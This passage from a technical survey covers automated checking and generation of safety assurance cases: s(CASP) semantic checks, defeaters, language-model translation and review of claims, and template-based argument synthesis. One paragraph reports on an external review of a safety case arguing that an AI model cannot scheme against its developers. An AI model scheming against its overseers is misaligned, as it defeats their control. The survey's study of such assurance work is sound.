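    claim(door_software, tests_use_finished_program, airliner)
```

Now suppose that the author needs to show that the software has no unintended function, and places the same subcase beneath that claim:

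```
?- claim(door_software, no_unintended_function, airliner).
```

This query fails, and a failed query gives no explanation. The user therefore runs the opposite query, with `not` in front of the claim. That one succeeds, and its explanation shows why the original failed:

```
not claim(door_software, no_unintended_function, airliner), because
    no_unintended_function differs from full_mcdc_coverage
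    no_unintended_function differs from tests_use_finished_program
    no_unintended_function differs from no_unreachable_code
```

No fact or rule in the program has the property the author wants. The solver detects the confusion between unreachable code and unintended functions without any information about what either phrase means.

A wrong type produces a different explanation. If the author binds C to `coverage_tool`, the opposite query succeeds because of `not code(coverage_tool)`. The program lists the coverage tool as a tool, and nothing in the program makes it code. But the test would have passed if somebody had added the line `code(coverage_tool)`.

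*Semantic Analysis of Assurance Cases using s(CASP)* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates the same tests on a theory of safe driving, with Tim as the driver.

### Doubts in the program

A theory's standing defeaters need a place in the program too. To measure coverage, many tools insert extra instructions into the program under test, so the tested copy differs from the one that will fly. The theory's authors could record this doubt by adding one more condition to the end of the rule:

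```
    -tested_copy_behaves_differently(C)
```

The minus sign means that the statement after it is false. This is a stronger requirement than `not`, which means only that the solver cannot prove the statement:

| What the program contains about the defeater | `not defeater` | `-defeater` |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Succeeds | Fails |
| A fact that it is false | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A fact that it is true | Fails | Fails |

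Varadarajan and colleagues use the minus sign in their rules. Adding the doubt to the rule makes the claim about unreachable code unproved until the engineers refute the doubt, perhaps by running the same tests on both copies, and add the fact `-tested_copy_behaves_differently(door_software)`.

If the doubt is justified, the claim is unproved but not necessarily false, because the door software may contain no unreachable code even though these tests cannot show it. Varadarajan and colleagues have a separate pair of rules for what they call an exact defeater, which is true exactly when the claim is false. Proving an exact defeater makes the claim false, and disproving it makes the claim true.

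The solver accepts the one-line fact that refutes a defeater, regardless of the reasons behind it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a written record for each defeater, containing the rationale for including it or later dismissing it, the assumptions behind that judgement and the possible impact. A reviewer who sees that the engineers dismissed the doubt about the tested copy could then check whether they compared the two copies.

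These rules treat recorded doubts strictly, but a doubt that nobody has recorded adds no condition to the rule and so blocks nothing. s(CASP) searches only the program, so finding no defeater there is not evidence that none exists. Murugesan and colleagues are exploring ways to generate defeaters from missing information, for example by raising a doubt when nothing in the case shows that a test passed. This would catch a gap only where someone has specified what information to expect.

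Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, tried to estimate how many defeaters a search had missed. He asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims from the report on HARDENS, a demonstration protection system for a nuclear reactor, and then applied a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch and tag some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have tags. If the two searches find n₁ and n₂ defeaters, of which m are the same, the estimated total is

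N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

For example, two lists of 20 that share 13 entries give an estimate of 20 × 20 / 13, or about 31. Bloomfield estimated about 30 from the models' top 20 defeaters and about 70 from lists of around 40.

He calls these figures speculative. The formula assumes that the two searches are independent, but models trained on similar text probably overlook similar things. If so, they agree more often than independent searchers would, which makes m too large and N too small. Neither model found the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though they found the general class it belongs to.

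### Checks on the whole case

A subcase can follow its template perfectly and still conflict with something elsewhere in the case. Murugesan and colleagues describe four further checks:

| Check | What it looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Claims that contradict each other | A component has "no vulnerabilities" and also "residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | An object without a property that a claim about it needs | Software that meets its intent and is correct, but has not been shown to be innocuous |
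| Completeness | An object without a property that all objects of its type need | A security assessment that is not marked complete |
| Coexistence of theories | Theories that should not be used together | Requirements testing at one assurance level and code coverage at another |

The consistency check is necessary because a solver recognises a contradiction only between a statement and its explicit negation. "Good driving habits" and "bad driving habits" are opposites to a reader, but to the solver they are two unrelated labels. Somebody who knows the subject has to write a rule that forbids the combination:

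```
false :-
    claim(X, no_vulnerabilities, E),
    claim(X, residual_security_risks, E).
```

The rule applies only when both claims are about the same object X in the same environment E. It correctly does not flag a server that has no known vulnerabilities on an isolated network but several on the internet. To run the check, the user enters the query `?- true`, which adds no conditions of its own, and s(CASP) reports any forbidden combination it finds in the case.

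An adequacy rule lists the properties that a claim requires. For the claim that ArduCopter's requirements testing conforms to DO-178C, the rule requires evidence that the test cases cover the requirements, that the tests passed, and that they achieved structural coverage. In the example about Tim, a rule could require testimonials from at least two safe drivers. These rules are like small theories without the explanations. They are convenient when a case goes through many versions, because software can reapply them after every change.

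Adequacy rules, like the property test, depend on exact labels. Murugesan and colleagues call ArduCopter's third required property `innocuous` in one sentence and `is_innocuous` in another. A reader hardly notices the difference, but if the rule used one label and the case used the other, the solver would report the property as missing.

The completeness check compares the case with the author's own lists of items. In the ArduCopter case, every item of type "assessment" must have the property "process complete", and in the paper's illustration the check finds that the security assessment lacks it. The check would have found nothing if the author had left the security assessment off the list. In their 2023 paper, the group also proposed a rule that a case must use every listed item at least once. If the list includes several kinds of vehicle inspection record and Tim's case uses only one,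 the check gives a warning. The author can stop the warning by supplying the other records or by removing them from the list, which adds no evidence.

### Conflicts between theories

Two good theories can conflict when an author uses them together. DO-178C has five assurance levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would not affect safety. The ArduCopter rule reports a conflict if the same object has requirements testing to level C and code coverage to level A.

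The combination matters because the coverage argument depends on the tests. Level A coverage includes MC/DC, and the MC/DC theory has the precondition that the requirements-based tests are complete. If the team planned and reviewed those tests only to level C, the case would have a high coverage figure based on weaker tests than the level A theory requires. Each subcase could still pass its own check, because the fault is in how the subcases are combined.

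The rule covers only one pair of properties, so catching level B testing with level A coverage would require another rule. With five levels and two kinds of activity, there are 20 mismatched pairs, so it would be better to record the level as a separate item and forbid any difference between the two activities. But this would be too strict for a project with a good reason to exceed the required level in one activity.

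All four checks have the same limitation. In one of Murugesan and colleagues' examples, a testimonial praises Tim's driving but mentions a minor collision that the licensing authority never recorded. This contradicts the claim that he has never had an accident. Jon's father would notice the contradiction on reading the testimonial, but s(CASP) could detect it only if someone had entered the collision as a property of Tim and written a rule that a collision counts as an accident.

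### How well the checks work

There is little evidence of how many real faults these checks find. Murugesan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that preliminary results were promising. In 2024, after trials on industrial case studies in avionics and nuclear power, they reported positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases. Neither paper gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with unaided reviewers. They planned to improve the tool's analysis of large cases that combine several complex theories, where reviewers most need help.

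Researchers could test the checks fairly by taking cases that experts consider sound, planting known faults in them, such as a wrong type, a missing property or a pair of conflicting theories, and counting how many the checks find. If the same people chose the faults and wrote the rules, the checks could find every planted fault, but that would be little evidence of how well they find the faults that engineers actually make.

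*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a manual review of an argument that an AI model is unable to scheme against its developers. Two members of the review team each took one branch of the argument, examined every element for logical validity and then criticised the other's work. The team found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms, missing side-claims, unresolved defeaters and evidence incorporated incorrectly. Software that checks structure could have found the missing side-claims, if its rules required one at every step, and any defeaters already recorded as open, but somebody had to read the argument to see that its terms were poorly defined.

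### Translating English claims into logic

All the semantic checks assume that the formal version of a claim means the same as the English. Entering the formal version by hand is slow, so Bloomfield tested whether a language model could do it. He took 285 claims from real safety cases, made them anonymous and asked Gemini Pro to turn each one into a subject, verb and object. The model then translated the result back into English for comparison with the original.

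| Result | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct match | 101 | 35% |
| Meaning preserved, with minor differences | 148 | 52% |
| Meaning altered or lost | 36 | 13% |

The model usually preserved simple statements but tended to drop qualifications from longer ones. For example, it shortened "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" to "complexities" and omitted "necessary to support safe operations" from one claim. It also introduced abbreviations, such as ALARP for "as low as reasonably practicable", which would fail a check that requires labels to match exactly.

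A 13% error rate becomes serious when an argument needs many claims. If errors were independent, a subcase with ten claims would have about a 26% chance of keeping the meaning of all ten. Templates reduce the problem because specialists can check a theory's formal claims in advance, and the user translates only the claim that the subcase must support.

Translation back into English makes large losses easy to see, but it can hide a wrong guess. One of Bloomfield's 285 items was the phrase "Threat assessment by system architecture", which has no verb, so the model has to supply one. Suppose the author meant that the assessment "is performed" but the model chose "is adequate". An assessment can be performed without being adequate, but the translation back would also contain "is adequate" and read naturally, and the original phrase has no verb that would expose the mistake.

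Bloomfield's categories come from this same comparison, so the 87% of claims in the top two rows may include some hidden errors. He recommends sending phrases, questions and complicated sentences to a person before translation, forbidding new abbreviations, and using a standard form for negation. He also suggests that many safety claims need more parts than subject, verb and object. If a claim is hard to translate, its English may need rewriting.

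### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also review the English text without a formal version. Yu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They gave the models four published GSN cases, for a driverless car's trajectory prediction, a lane management system, a pump for pain relief and a messaging server. Each model reviewed each case against each of four criteria from the GSN standard, using three styles of prompt and five repetitions of each, for a total of 960 reviews.

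Two assessors agreed on guidelines, and one of them then scored every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). These are the averages over all three:

| Model | Basic prompt | With step-by-step instructions | With instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
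| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

Step-by-step instructions helped every model, but the averages hide a large gap between how informative the reviews were and how useful they were. When DeepSeek-R1 had an example and looked for weaknesses in the argument, its reviews scored well for informativeness (1.1) but much worse for usefulness (3.0). The reviews also included complaints about supporting documents that the researchers had not given the models, which would waste the time of an engineer who had those documents.

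The models also rated the cases themselves, and their ratings hardly agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. Of the twelve values, nine were negative and the highest was 0.15.

Some mistakes were about structure. The pump case used the label G3 for two goals, an unsupported one, "overinfusion is mitigated", and a supported one, "underinfusion is mitigated". Gemini classified both as unsupported. All four models sometimes missed repeated labels or unsupported goals. A short conventional program would find every repeated label and every goal with nothing beneath it, so there is little reason to use a language model for this.

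All four models are now old, so the scores are more useful for deciding what to test than for judging what current models can do. The scores record an assessor's opinion of the reviews. Because the study had no agreed list of the faults in each case, it could not measure what proportion of them the models found.

Even experts disagree about what counts as a good criticism. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 defeaters that a language model had written for an adaptive cruise control and for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The reviewers gave the same score for why the flaw mattered to 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters (56%),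 but chance would have produced about 57% agreement because both gave most defeaters the top score.

Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to score defeaters, using defeaters that the reviewers had agreed on. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means no errors. The software would make scoring more consistent, but it learned from the clearer cases. It can score a defeater that experts disagree about, but the score doesn't settle who is right.

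In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) used graph neural networks, which learn from the connections between boxes as well as the text in them. Given a real link and a false one, their networks would rank the real one higher about 76% of the time. This could help a reviewer find a box attached in the wrong place, though they present the method as a diagnostic aid and not a measure of quality. They also compared cases written by GPT-4o with human versions. GPT-4o reproduced most of the content but not the structure, and its links had F1 scores of only 0.18 and 0.50 in two collections.

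### NASA's critique

In a survey for NASA, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) reviewed 14 works and concluded that none had demonstrated that language models are effective at either task. Only eight described a study of effectiveness. Some of these tested a model on questions about notation that are answered in online manuals. Others asked a model to reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had already written. The originals came from papers older than the models' training data, so a model might have repeated them. They were also much smaller than a real safety argument.

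Part of this criticism does not apply to Yu and colleagues' later study, because the researchers did not score the models on how closely they matched an existing review. But they also used published cases, and they acknowledge that some may have been in the training data.

Graydon and Lehman's deeper objection is that nobody knows how well people check a model's review, which is a different task from reviewing a case. A reviewer given a long, fluent list of comments may read the argument less carefully. Bloomfield noticed similar risks in his own search for defeaters, which he found somewhat addictive. He warned that it could displace actual thinking and bury important issues among minor ones.

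Dycke and Gurevych (2026) give another reason for caution. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, they found that flaws in a paper's logic had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic reviewers produced. Assurance cases set out their reasoning more explicitly than most papers do, which might make flaws easier to find. Researchers could test models on assurance cases with the same method, by giving a model a sound subcase and a copy with one faulty step and checking whether the reviews differ.

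Graydon and Lehman also point out that people working without a language model can use other aids. If a model is useful because it has learned common defeaters, people could use a checklist of those defeaters instead. A theory's standing defeaters are already such a checklist. A trial could give one group of reviewers the theory's list and another a language model, then compare how many planted faults each group finds and how long it takes.

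## Building a subcase from a template chosen by a person

Software that builds a subcase directly from a template cannot accidentally drop a branch or reword a claim. In the simplest arrangement, a person chooses the template and the software fills it in.

Building a subcase from a template chosen by a person is much easier than having software find the template too. The software would have to compare the claim with every template in the library, check preconditions, and choose again for each subclaim that the first template leaves open. With five suitable templates at each of three levels, there are 125 possible subcases. Once a person has chosen the template, only its values remain to be filled in. The person has also judged whether the method suits the system, which is hard to automate.

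For a small theory, the user can pick the values from lists, but large cases have too many values for that. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* mentions a case for an air traffic control system that may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. But engineers have usually already recorded most of the values in hazard logs, design models and test reports, which tools can read.

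### Hazard tables in AdvoCATE

NASA's AdvoCATE builds an argument row by row from a table of values, as in the survey drone example. Denney calls this table a P-table.

Real hazard tables need some preparation first. In the table for NASA's Swift unmanned aircraft, for example, hazards contain other hazards. "Avionics system failure" includes "flight critical system failure", which includes "loss of Bank A". One cause of that loss is an electrical overload. The measure against it is wire sizing, which leads to the requirement that wires can bear the rated load plus a safety margin. Software converts the hazard table into a P-table, and in the published excerpt ten rows become an argument with 19 nodes.

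The lowest claims in this argument have the form "safety requirement r holds". A second pattern, for requirements and the methods that verify them, has a claim of the same form at its top, so its instances fit underneath these claims. Denney's NASA colleagues used pattern instantiation to build an argument for a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. The argument has more than 2,000 nodes and covers over 500 requirements.

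The conversion is a weak point because every form of hazard table needs its own pattern and its own mapping to a P-table. The Swift example seems to contain two errors. The requirement that all fasteners have locking mechanisms is RF.166 in the hazard table but RG.166 in the P-table and the argument. Mechanical decoupling has an identifier beginning with C, like the other cause, but the argument calls it a hazard mode. These may only be mistakes in preparing the figures, but AdvoCATE could not have caught the second because every parameter in this pattern has the type "string", which accepts any text.

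### System models and component contracts

A design model is another source of values, with the advantage that engineers keep it up to date for their own purposes. In *Tool-Supported Safety-Relevant Component Reuse*, Sljivo, Gallina and colleagues generate arguments from models in which each component has contracts. A contract is a pair (A, G), meaning that the component guarantees the behaviour G if its surroundings satisfy the assumption A.

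Their example is the control unit for the arm of a wheel loader, a vehicle that can travel at 70 km/h but must not move its arm above 20 km/h. One safety requirement is that the unit disables the arm at high speed. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers model the components in an editor called CHESS, and link each contract to the requirement it expresses and to the evidence that the component obeys it.
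2. A verification tool, OCRA, checks that the contracts of the parts together ensure the contract of the whole.
3. Software fills in an argument pattern for each component, using the names, contracts and evidence in the model.
4. The resulting arguments go to OpenCert, an editor for assurance cases.

For each requirement, the pattern has one claim that the contracts express the requirement correctly and another that the component satisfies the contracts with sufficient confidence. The second claim has subclaims that the contract's assumptions hold in this system and that the contract is divided correctly among the parts. The evidence is needed because OCRA checks only the model, so it can show that the contracts fit together but not that the finished software satisfies them.

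Contracts also help select the evidence that applies to a particular machine, a task that hazard tables leave to the user. A manufacturer may use the same component in several machines, and some of the evidence about it will apply to only some of them. Sljivo and colleagues therefore distinguish strong contracts, whose assumptions every machine must meet, from weak contracts, whose assumptions only some machines meet. In this wheel loader, the automatic position of the arm is fixed, while in others the operator can change it. A weak contract about positions set by the operator would not apply here, so the software would leave it and its evidence out of the argument.

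Alternatively, the software can rewrite a weak contract (A, G) as (true, A ⊃ G). The new contract has no assumptions, but it guarantees nothing where A is false, just as a template guarantees nothing when its precondition is false. Both methods depend on someone having written down every assumption the component makes.

### Guided use of theories in Clarissa

In Clarissa, the values come mainly from the claim that needs support. Varadarajan and colleagues describe the process as expert-guided synthesis, and it is available both for new cases and for regenerating a case after a change:

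1. The author enters the claim's object, property and environment.
2. The author chooses a theory from the library.
3. ASCE, the editor, checks that the items in the claim have the types in the theory's definition.
4. ASCE creates the subcase, including its evidence obligations, and attaches the theory's standing defeaters.

Suppose an author applies the MC/DC theory to the claim that the aircraft door software has no unreachable code. The new subcase would require the coverage report and the requirements-based tests. It would also include the standing doubt about whether the tested copy behaves like the copy used in flight. The author can link the evidence boxes to files in a repository, and ASCE checks that the links are valid.

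The fourth step is the main difference from AdvoCATE and the contract method, which produce arguments *for* a claim and leave objections to the reviewers. A Clarissa subcase starts with its known weaknesses visible, and ASCE lists every unresolved defeater, so nobody should mistake the subcase for a finished one. However, an author who meets the same five doubts in every project may start to paste in the same five answers. Varadarajan and colleagues give no measurements of how much time the guided process saves or how carefully authors handle the inserted defeaters.

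### Arguments for designs that software has verified

*SafeDSE* (Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki, 2026) uses software to design part of the system as well as the argument. It covers programs that process streams of data, such as images, on several processor cores. Some functions need a protective architecture, for instance a doer/checker pair, in which one component does the work and another checks the result. If the two run on the same core, a hardware fault there can disable both, so the protection depends on where each component runs.

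Engineers supply the safety requirements, the kinds of fault to guard against and a catalogue of architectures. A constraint solver then chooses an architecture for each function, places the components on cores and schedules them, usually at the lowest total cost. Each architecture has its own fragment of GSN argument, which serves as a template. The engineers therefore decide which templates are available, and the solver's choice of architectures determines which ones the argument uses.

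The verifier, a separate program that shares no code with the solver, recalculates every derived figure in the design and logs the result of each check. The argument generator then cites the log entries as evidence and words each claim to match what the check established. If two copies of a component run on hardware with separate power and clocks, the generator includes this in the claim. If they only run on different cores, it writes that they do and that they may share power and clocks.

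A check of the design cannot establish everything. It can show that a checker runs on a different core, but not that the checker would recognise a wrong result. The generator marks such claims as undeveloped and states the reason. Every branch has to end either in a check that passed or in an undeveloped claim with a reason, and a missing log entry counts as a failed check. In three published examples, the share of branches ending in a check was as follows:

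| Faults considered | Branch ends | Ends that cite a check | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random hardware faults | 31 | 16 | 52% |
| Hardware and systematic faults | 39 | 19 | 49% |
| Both, with three versions of the software | 53 | 33 | 62% |

Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki stress that these percentages measure how much can be settled from the design alone, not whether the argument is adequate. Engineers still have to work through the remaining branches and search for defeaters themselves.

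The generator produces no argument if the verifier has rejected the design, if a chosen architecture is missing from the catalogue, or if the user names a kind of fault that does not fit the design. The catalogue rule was added after an early version of the generator was given a function protected by three separately written versions of its software, an architecture missing from its catalogue. It produced a well-formed argument that the function was safe because of its development process alone.

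A second failure was more serious. To test the verifier, Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki corrupted 421 correct designs so that each broke one requirement. The first version of the verifier took some figures, such as execution times, from the design it was checking. It rejected only 191 of the corrupted designs, and the generator wrote an argument for each of the other 230. The current version recalculates those figures and rejects all 421. The reliability of a generated argument depends on the checks behind it, and a reader could not have told from the 230 faulty arguments that those checks were too weak.

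### Filling in patterns with language models

All these methods need structured data, but much of what engineers know about a system is written in prose. In 2024, Odu and colleagues tested whether language models could use it to fill in GSN patterns. They used five systems for which other researchers had published both a pattern and a finished case: a collision avoidance system for drones (ACAS Xu), an underwater vehicle (BlueROV2), an infusion pump, an instant messaging server and DeepMind's system for diagnosing eye disease.

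They first turned each pattern into a list of statements. For example, `SupportedBy(G5, S3, 7)` means that strategy S3 supports goal G5 at the seventh level of the diagram. They then asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to write the case, using nine kinds of prompt. The simplest prompt only named the system and asked for a case in GSN. The other eight included the pattern and rules for reading it, and added different combinations of a worked example (the DeepMind case), information about the system and an explanation of GSN. They ran these eight prompts five times on each model for each of four test systems, which produced 320 cases.

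The researchers compared each case with the published one using three measures. Exact match compares characters, BLEU compares short sequences of words, and semantic similarity compares lists of numbers that represent the texts' content. Identical texts score 1 on all three. Without the pattern, the median semantic similarity never exceeded 0.23, some cases contained elements that GSN does not have, such as "Inference", and one case used the letter S for both strategies and solutions.

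The best prompt combined the pattern and its rules with the worked example and information about the system. Two of the researchers also rated the cases from this prompt, from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). These are the results for GPT-4o, which did better than GPT-4 Turbo in most comparisons:

| System | Exact match | BLEU | Semantic similarity | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
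| ACAS Xu | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.0 |
| BlueROV2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 2.8 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.71 | 2.7 |
| Infusion pump | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 3.5 |

Odu and colleagues concluded that the models could follow a pattern but did less well than human experts, and recommended using the models only with human help. Both models are now long out of date, so the kinds of error they made are more informative than their scores.

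The models had particular trouble with repetition. A pattern may state that a part occurs "one or more times" without giving the number. The published BlueROV2 case has 24 elements. Given every kind of information, GPT-4o wrote a case with 42 elements and GPT-4 Turbo one with 18. One goal occurs three times in the published case but only once in GPT-4 Turbo's. This error cannot occur in AdvoCATE, which takes the number of copies from the rows of the table.

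### Why similarity does not measure soundness

One of the two BlueROV2 cases had more than twice as many elements as the other, yet the median semantic similarity for their prompt was almost the same for both models (0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo). The measure hardly reflected the difference in size.

Much of the similarity comes from text that the model only has to copy. For ACAS Xu, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.90 for similarity when its prompt contained the pattern, the rules and the system's name, but no other information about the system. Its training data may have included information about ACAS Xu. But the pattern's fixed wording also appears in the published case, so a model could score well by copying the pattern and inserting the name. For the infusion pump, where more of the text depends on the system, GPT-4o scored 0.81 with all the information and 0.37 without the information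 about the pump.

Even a perfect score can hide a serious error. Consider these two claims:

- The pump stops after the alarm sounds.
- The alarm sounds after the pump stops.

The first describes a safety function, whereas the second would be true of a pump that keeps running until its battery is flat. In its classic form, the semantic measure represents each text by a vector of word counts, **a** and **b**, and calculates

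similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Both claims contain the same words the same number of times, so **a** = **b** and the similarity is exactly 1. Newer methods of representing text account for word order, but they still measure how closely two texts are related, and a claim is closely related to its opposite.

The reference case may also be wrong. A model would get full marks for reproducing a published case along with its fallacies, and would lose marks for adding a real hazard that the case omitted. Similarity also does not closely follow the researchers' own ratings. GPT-4o's BlueROV2 cases scored 0.92 and its messaging server cases 0.71, but the researchers rated them about equally reasonable.

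### From patterns to company documents

Odu and colleagues selected the information about each system and put it in the prompt. In the later *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) let a language model search a company's documents for the values for the template. The company, Catalink, makes a wildfire monitoring system called PATROLIoT and has to show that it complies with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

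The model starts with one requirement from the Act and a short description of the product. It searches the design documents, test reports and audit records, and refines its search based on what it finds. It then writes a tree of claims, arguments and evidence in a fixed format. Each item of evidence has a field for its source. Everything runs on local computers, so confidential documents do not leave the company.

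The researchers generated 70 cases for seven requirements, and 307 of the 356 evidence boxes in them (86%) cited a source. This measure is more useful than similarity because it needs no reference case and a reader can follow each citation. But Ikhwantri and colleagues point out that it measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. A box that cites a test report counts even if the tests failed.

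They therefore trained a second, smaller model to judge whether each item in a case supports the claim above it. Its accuracy was 0.88 on records from an independent auditor, but that test set contained at most 30 pairs of statements, so one more mistake would have lowered the figure by at least three percentage points. The model's negative training examples pair evidence with a claim that the evidence does not directly support, such as an unrelated claim elsewhere in the tree. These examples teach it to recognise evidence on the wrong subject, but not necessarily a report on the wrong version of the software.

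Giving up the template also means that no theory explains why the subclaims are sufficient. The format requires claims, arguments and evidence, but the model determines how each requirement is divided. A natural next step would be to combine the two approaches, with a theory supplying the structure and a model searching the documents for the values.

### Missing, outdated and invented values

A tool can fill in a template only with the data it has. The Swift table lists a switch that sticks open but no measure against it, so that branch of the argument stops at the claim that the failure "is managed", which at least makes the gap visible. In the PATROLIoT cases, Ikhwantri and colleagues treat the 49 evidence boxes without a source as signs of missing documentation. They may be right, but the search could also have missed documents that exist, so someone has to check before the company spends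 money on new tests.

Data can also go out of date after the tool has read them. *OntoGSN* notes that people usually handle an argument as a graph separate from the evidence and the processes that produce it. One remedy is to regenerate the argument automatically. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes PRISM2GSN, a plugin that reruns the PRISM model checker and writes a new GSN argument in AdvoCATE's format whenever an engineer saves a file of properties. The engineers then add some details by hand, such as a mark for evidence that will arrive only during operation. A tool that regenerates arguments has to preserve these additions, or people will have to redo them each time.

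As a simpler safeguard, SafeDSE includes checksums of the design and the log in each argument, so a reader can check whether the argument belongs to the current version.

Language models add the risk of invented values. *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs* (2026), which also covers linking generated arguments to evidence, treats such hallucination as a central concern. A table-driven tool leaves a gap where a value is missing, but a language model can fill it with a plausible sentence. The published BlueROV2 case leaves two branches undeveloped, and GPT-4o developed both. It may have drawn the content from its prompt or made it up, and none of the three similarity measures shows which.

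Requiring a citation for every value helps only if software also checks that the cited item exists. Bahrami and Attarzadeh-Niaki tested such a check by damaging 300 generated arguments in six ways. Their first audit program caught 250. The 50 it missed all cited an entry beyond the end of the log, and the current program catches those too. For prose documents, software could check that a quoted passage appears in the file, while a person judges whether it supports the claim.

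To make this possible, a tool would have to store the file, version and location behind each value, along with any conversion applied to it. AdvoCATE can already attach such information to a node, including which part of the pattern produced it. With a complete record, a reviewer could quickly trace RG.166 back to RF.166. The PATROLIoT citations are less precise. Of the 42 different source entries they refer to, 20 have no file extension, so it may be unclear which document some entries refer to.

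Even a complete record doesn't guarantee that the source data are correct. SafeDSE's solver and verifier use the same table of worst-case execution times. If a time in the table is too short, the design can pass every check and the argument will cite the checks correctly, but the finished system may miss its deadlines. The generated argument therefore lists the accuracy of these times as an assumption, and somebody has to support it by analysing or measuring the software on the real hardware.

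## Searching a library of templates to build a case automatically

Software can fill in templates, but someone writing a large case still has many decisions to make, because every new subclaim needs either evidence or another template. The Synthesis Assistant, one of the Clarissa tools, makes these decisions by searching a library of theories. Varadarajan and colleagues expect it to reduce errors, speed up the work and remove unnecessary variation between cases, which would make them easier to review. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) calls it a research tool.

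Generating a case from rules predates the Synthesis Assistant. In *Resolute* (2014), Gacek, Backes and colleagues combined a model of a system's architecture with logical rules and the results of formal analyses to keep the case consistent with the design as the design changed. The Synthesis Assistant takes its rules from theories, each of which should have a reviewed justification.

### Inputs, rules and outputs

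The user supplies five inputs:

- a top claim in formal notation, which the user can write directly or import from ASCE;
- a description of the system, including its components and the code, requirements and tests that belong to them;
- the theories, which provide rules for developing the argument;
- possible defeaters;
- the available evidence.

The tool produces candidate arguments, each as a diagram with a written summary. People then select one and bring it into ASCE, where experts develop it further.

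The inputs are in ErgoAI, a language for writing facts and rules that software can reason with. A theory has two kinds of statement. The first defines a type of claim:

```
kgOnt(kgTopConc, sys, meets, RFPreq).
```

Here `kgTopConc` is a label, and the other three terms are a subject, a property and an object. The claim is that a system meets the requirements in a request for proposals. Both `sys` and `RFPreq` are classes, so the statement covers any system and any such requirements. The second kind of statement connects claims into an argument step:

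```
theoryRuleConnection(kg1, {kg11, kg12},
    'split into funct and non-funct requirements').
```

This means that claim `kg1` follows from claims `kg11` and `kg12`, and the quoted words describe the step. The user then lists the specific items in each class.

A simple theory of requirements-based testing might look like this:

```
kgOnt(kg1, software, implements, requirements).
kgOnt(kg2, tests, cover, requirements).
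kgOnt(kg3, software, passes, tests).
theoryRuleConnection(kg1, {kg2, kg3}, 'requirements-based testing').
```

The software has to pass the same tests that cover the requirements. Suppose a project has two sets of tests. Set 1 covers every requirement, but the software fails some of its tests. The software passes all of set 2, which covers only half the requirements. Each subclaim is true of one of the sets, so a tool that matched only the classes would wrongly accept the parent claim. The tool must therefore bind `tests` to the same set in both subclaims.

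The rule also describes the step without giving a reason to believe it, so the search can use a rule that nobody has reviewed. Unlike ASCE's own format, the triple of subject, property and object has no separate place for the environment. Unless the author includes the environment in one of the three terms, the tool could reuse a result about a 32-bit processor for a 16-bit one.

In *Assuring Transformative Technologies*, Bloomfield (2024) applied the tool to HARDENS, a demonstration protection system for a nuclear reactor. Ten generic theories were enough to explain the core of the case, although the system also needed some specific additions. Eight of the ten divide a claim into parts. One, for example, defines "correctly captured" requirements as traceable, consistent and complete. These eight are much less substantial than the theory of MC/DC testing, which has to explain why a measurement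 supports a conclusion.

### How the search works

A search of this kind can work backwards from the top claim, as s(CASP) works backwards from a query:

1. Take a claim that has no support yet. If an item of evidence directly establishes it, attach the evidence and move to the next claim.
2. Otherwise, find every template whose generic top claim matches, and bind its parameters.
3. Discard any template with a false precondition.
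4. Choose one of the remaining templates and add its subclaims, side-claims and standing defeaters to the case.
5. Repeat the process for each new claim.
6. If a claim has neither evidence nor a suitable template, return to the most recent choice and try an alternative. If there is none, keep the claim and report it as a gap.

The table shows an example library of four templates, leaving out their side-claims for brevity. S stands for the software and R for its requirements. The first two templates resemble theories in the HARDENS case.

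| Template | Claim it supports | Subclaims it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and implement | S meets the customer's needs | R captures those needs; S implements R |
| Capture | R captures the customer's needs | R is traceable to the needs; R is consistent; R is complete |
| Proof | S implements R | A proof shows that S satisfies R; the proof tool is reliable |
| Testing | S implements R | The tests cover R; S passes the tests |

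The proof template also has the precondition that R is in a formal notation.

Let S be the aircraft door software, with its requirements in CLEAR. Its developers have a traceability table, a consistency report, a proof report, a test coverage report and a log in which every test passed. The search proceeds as follows:

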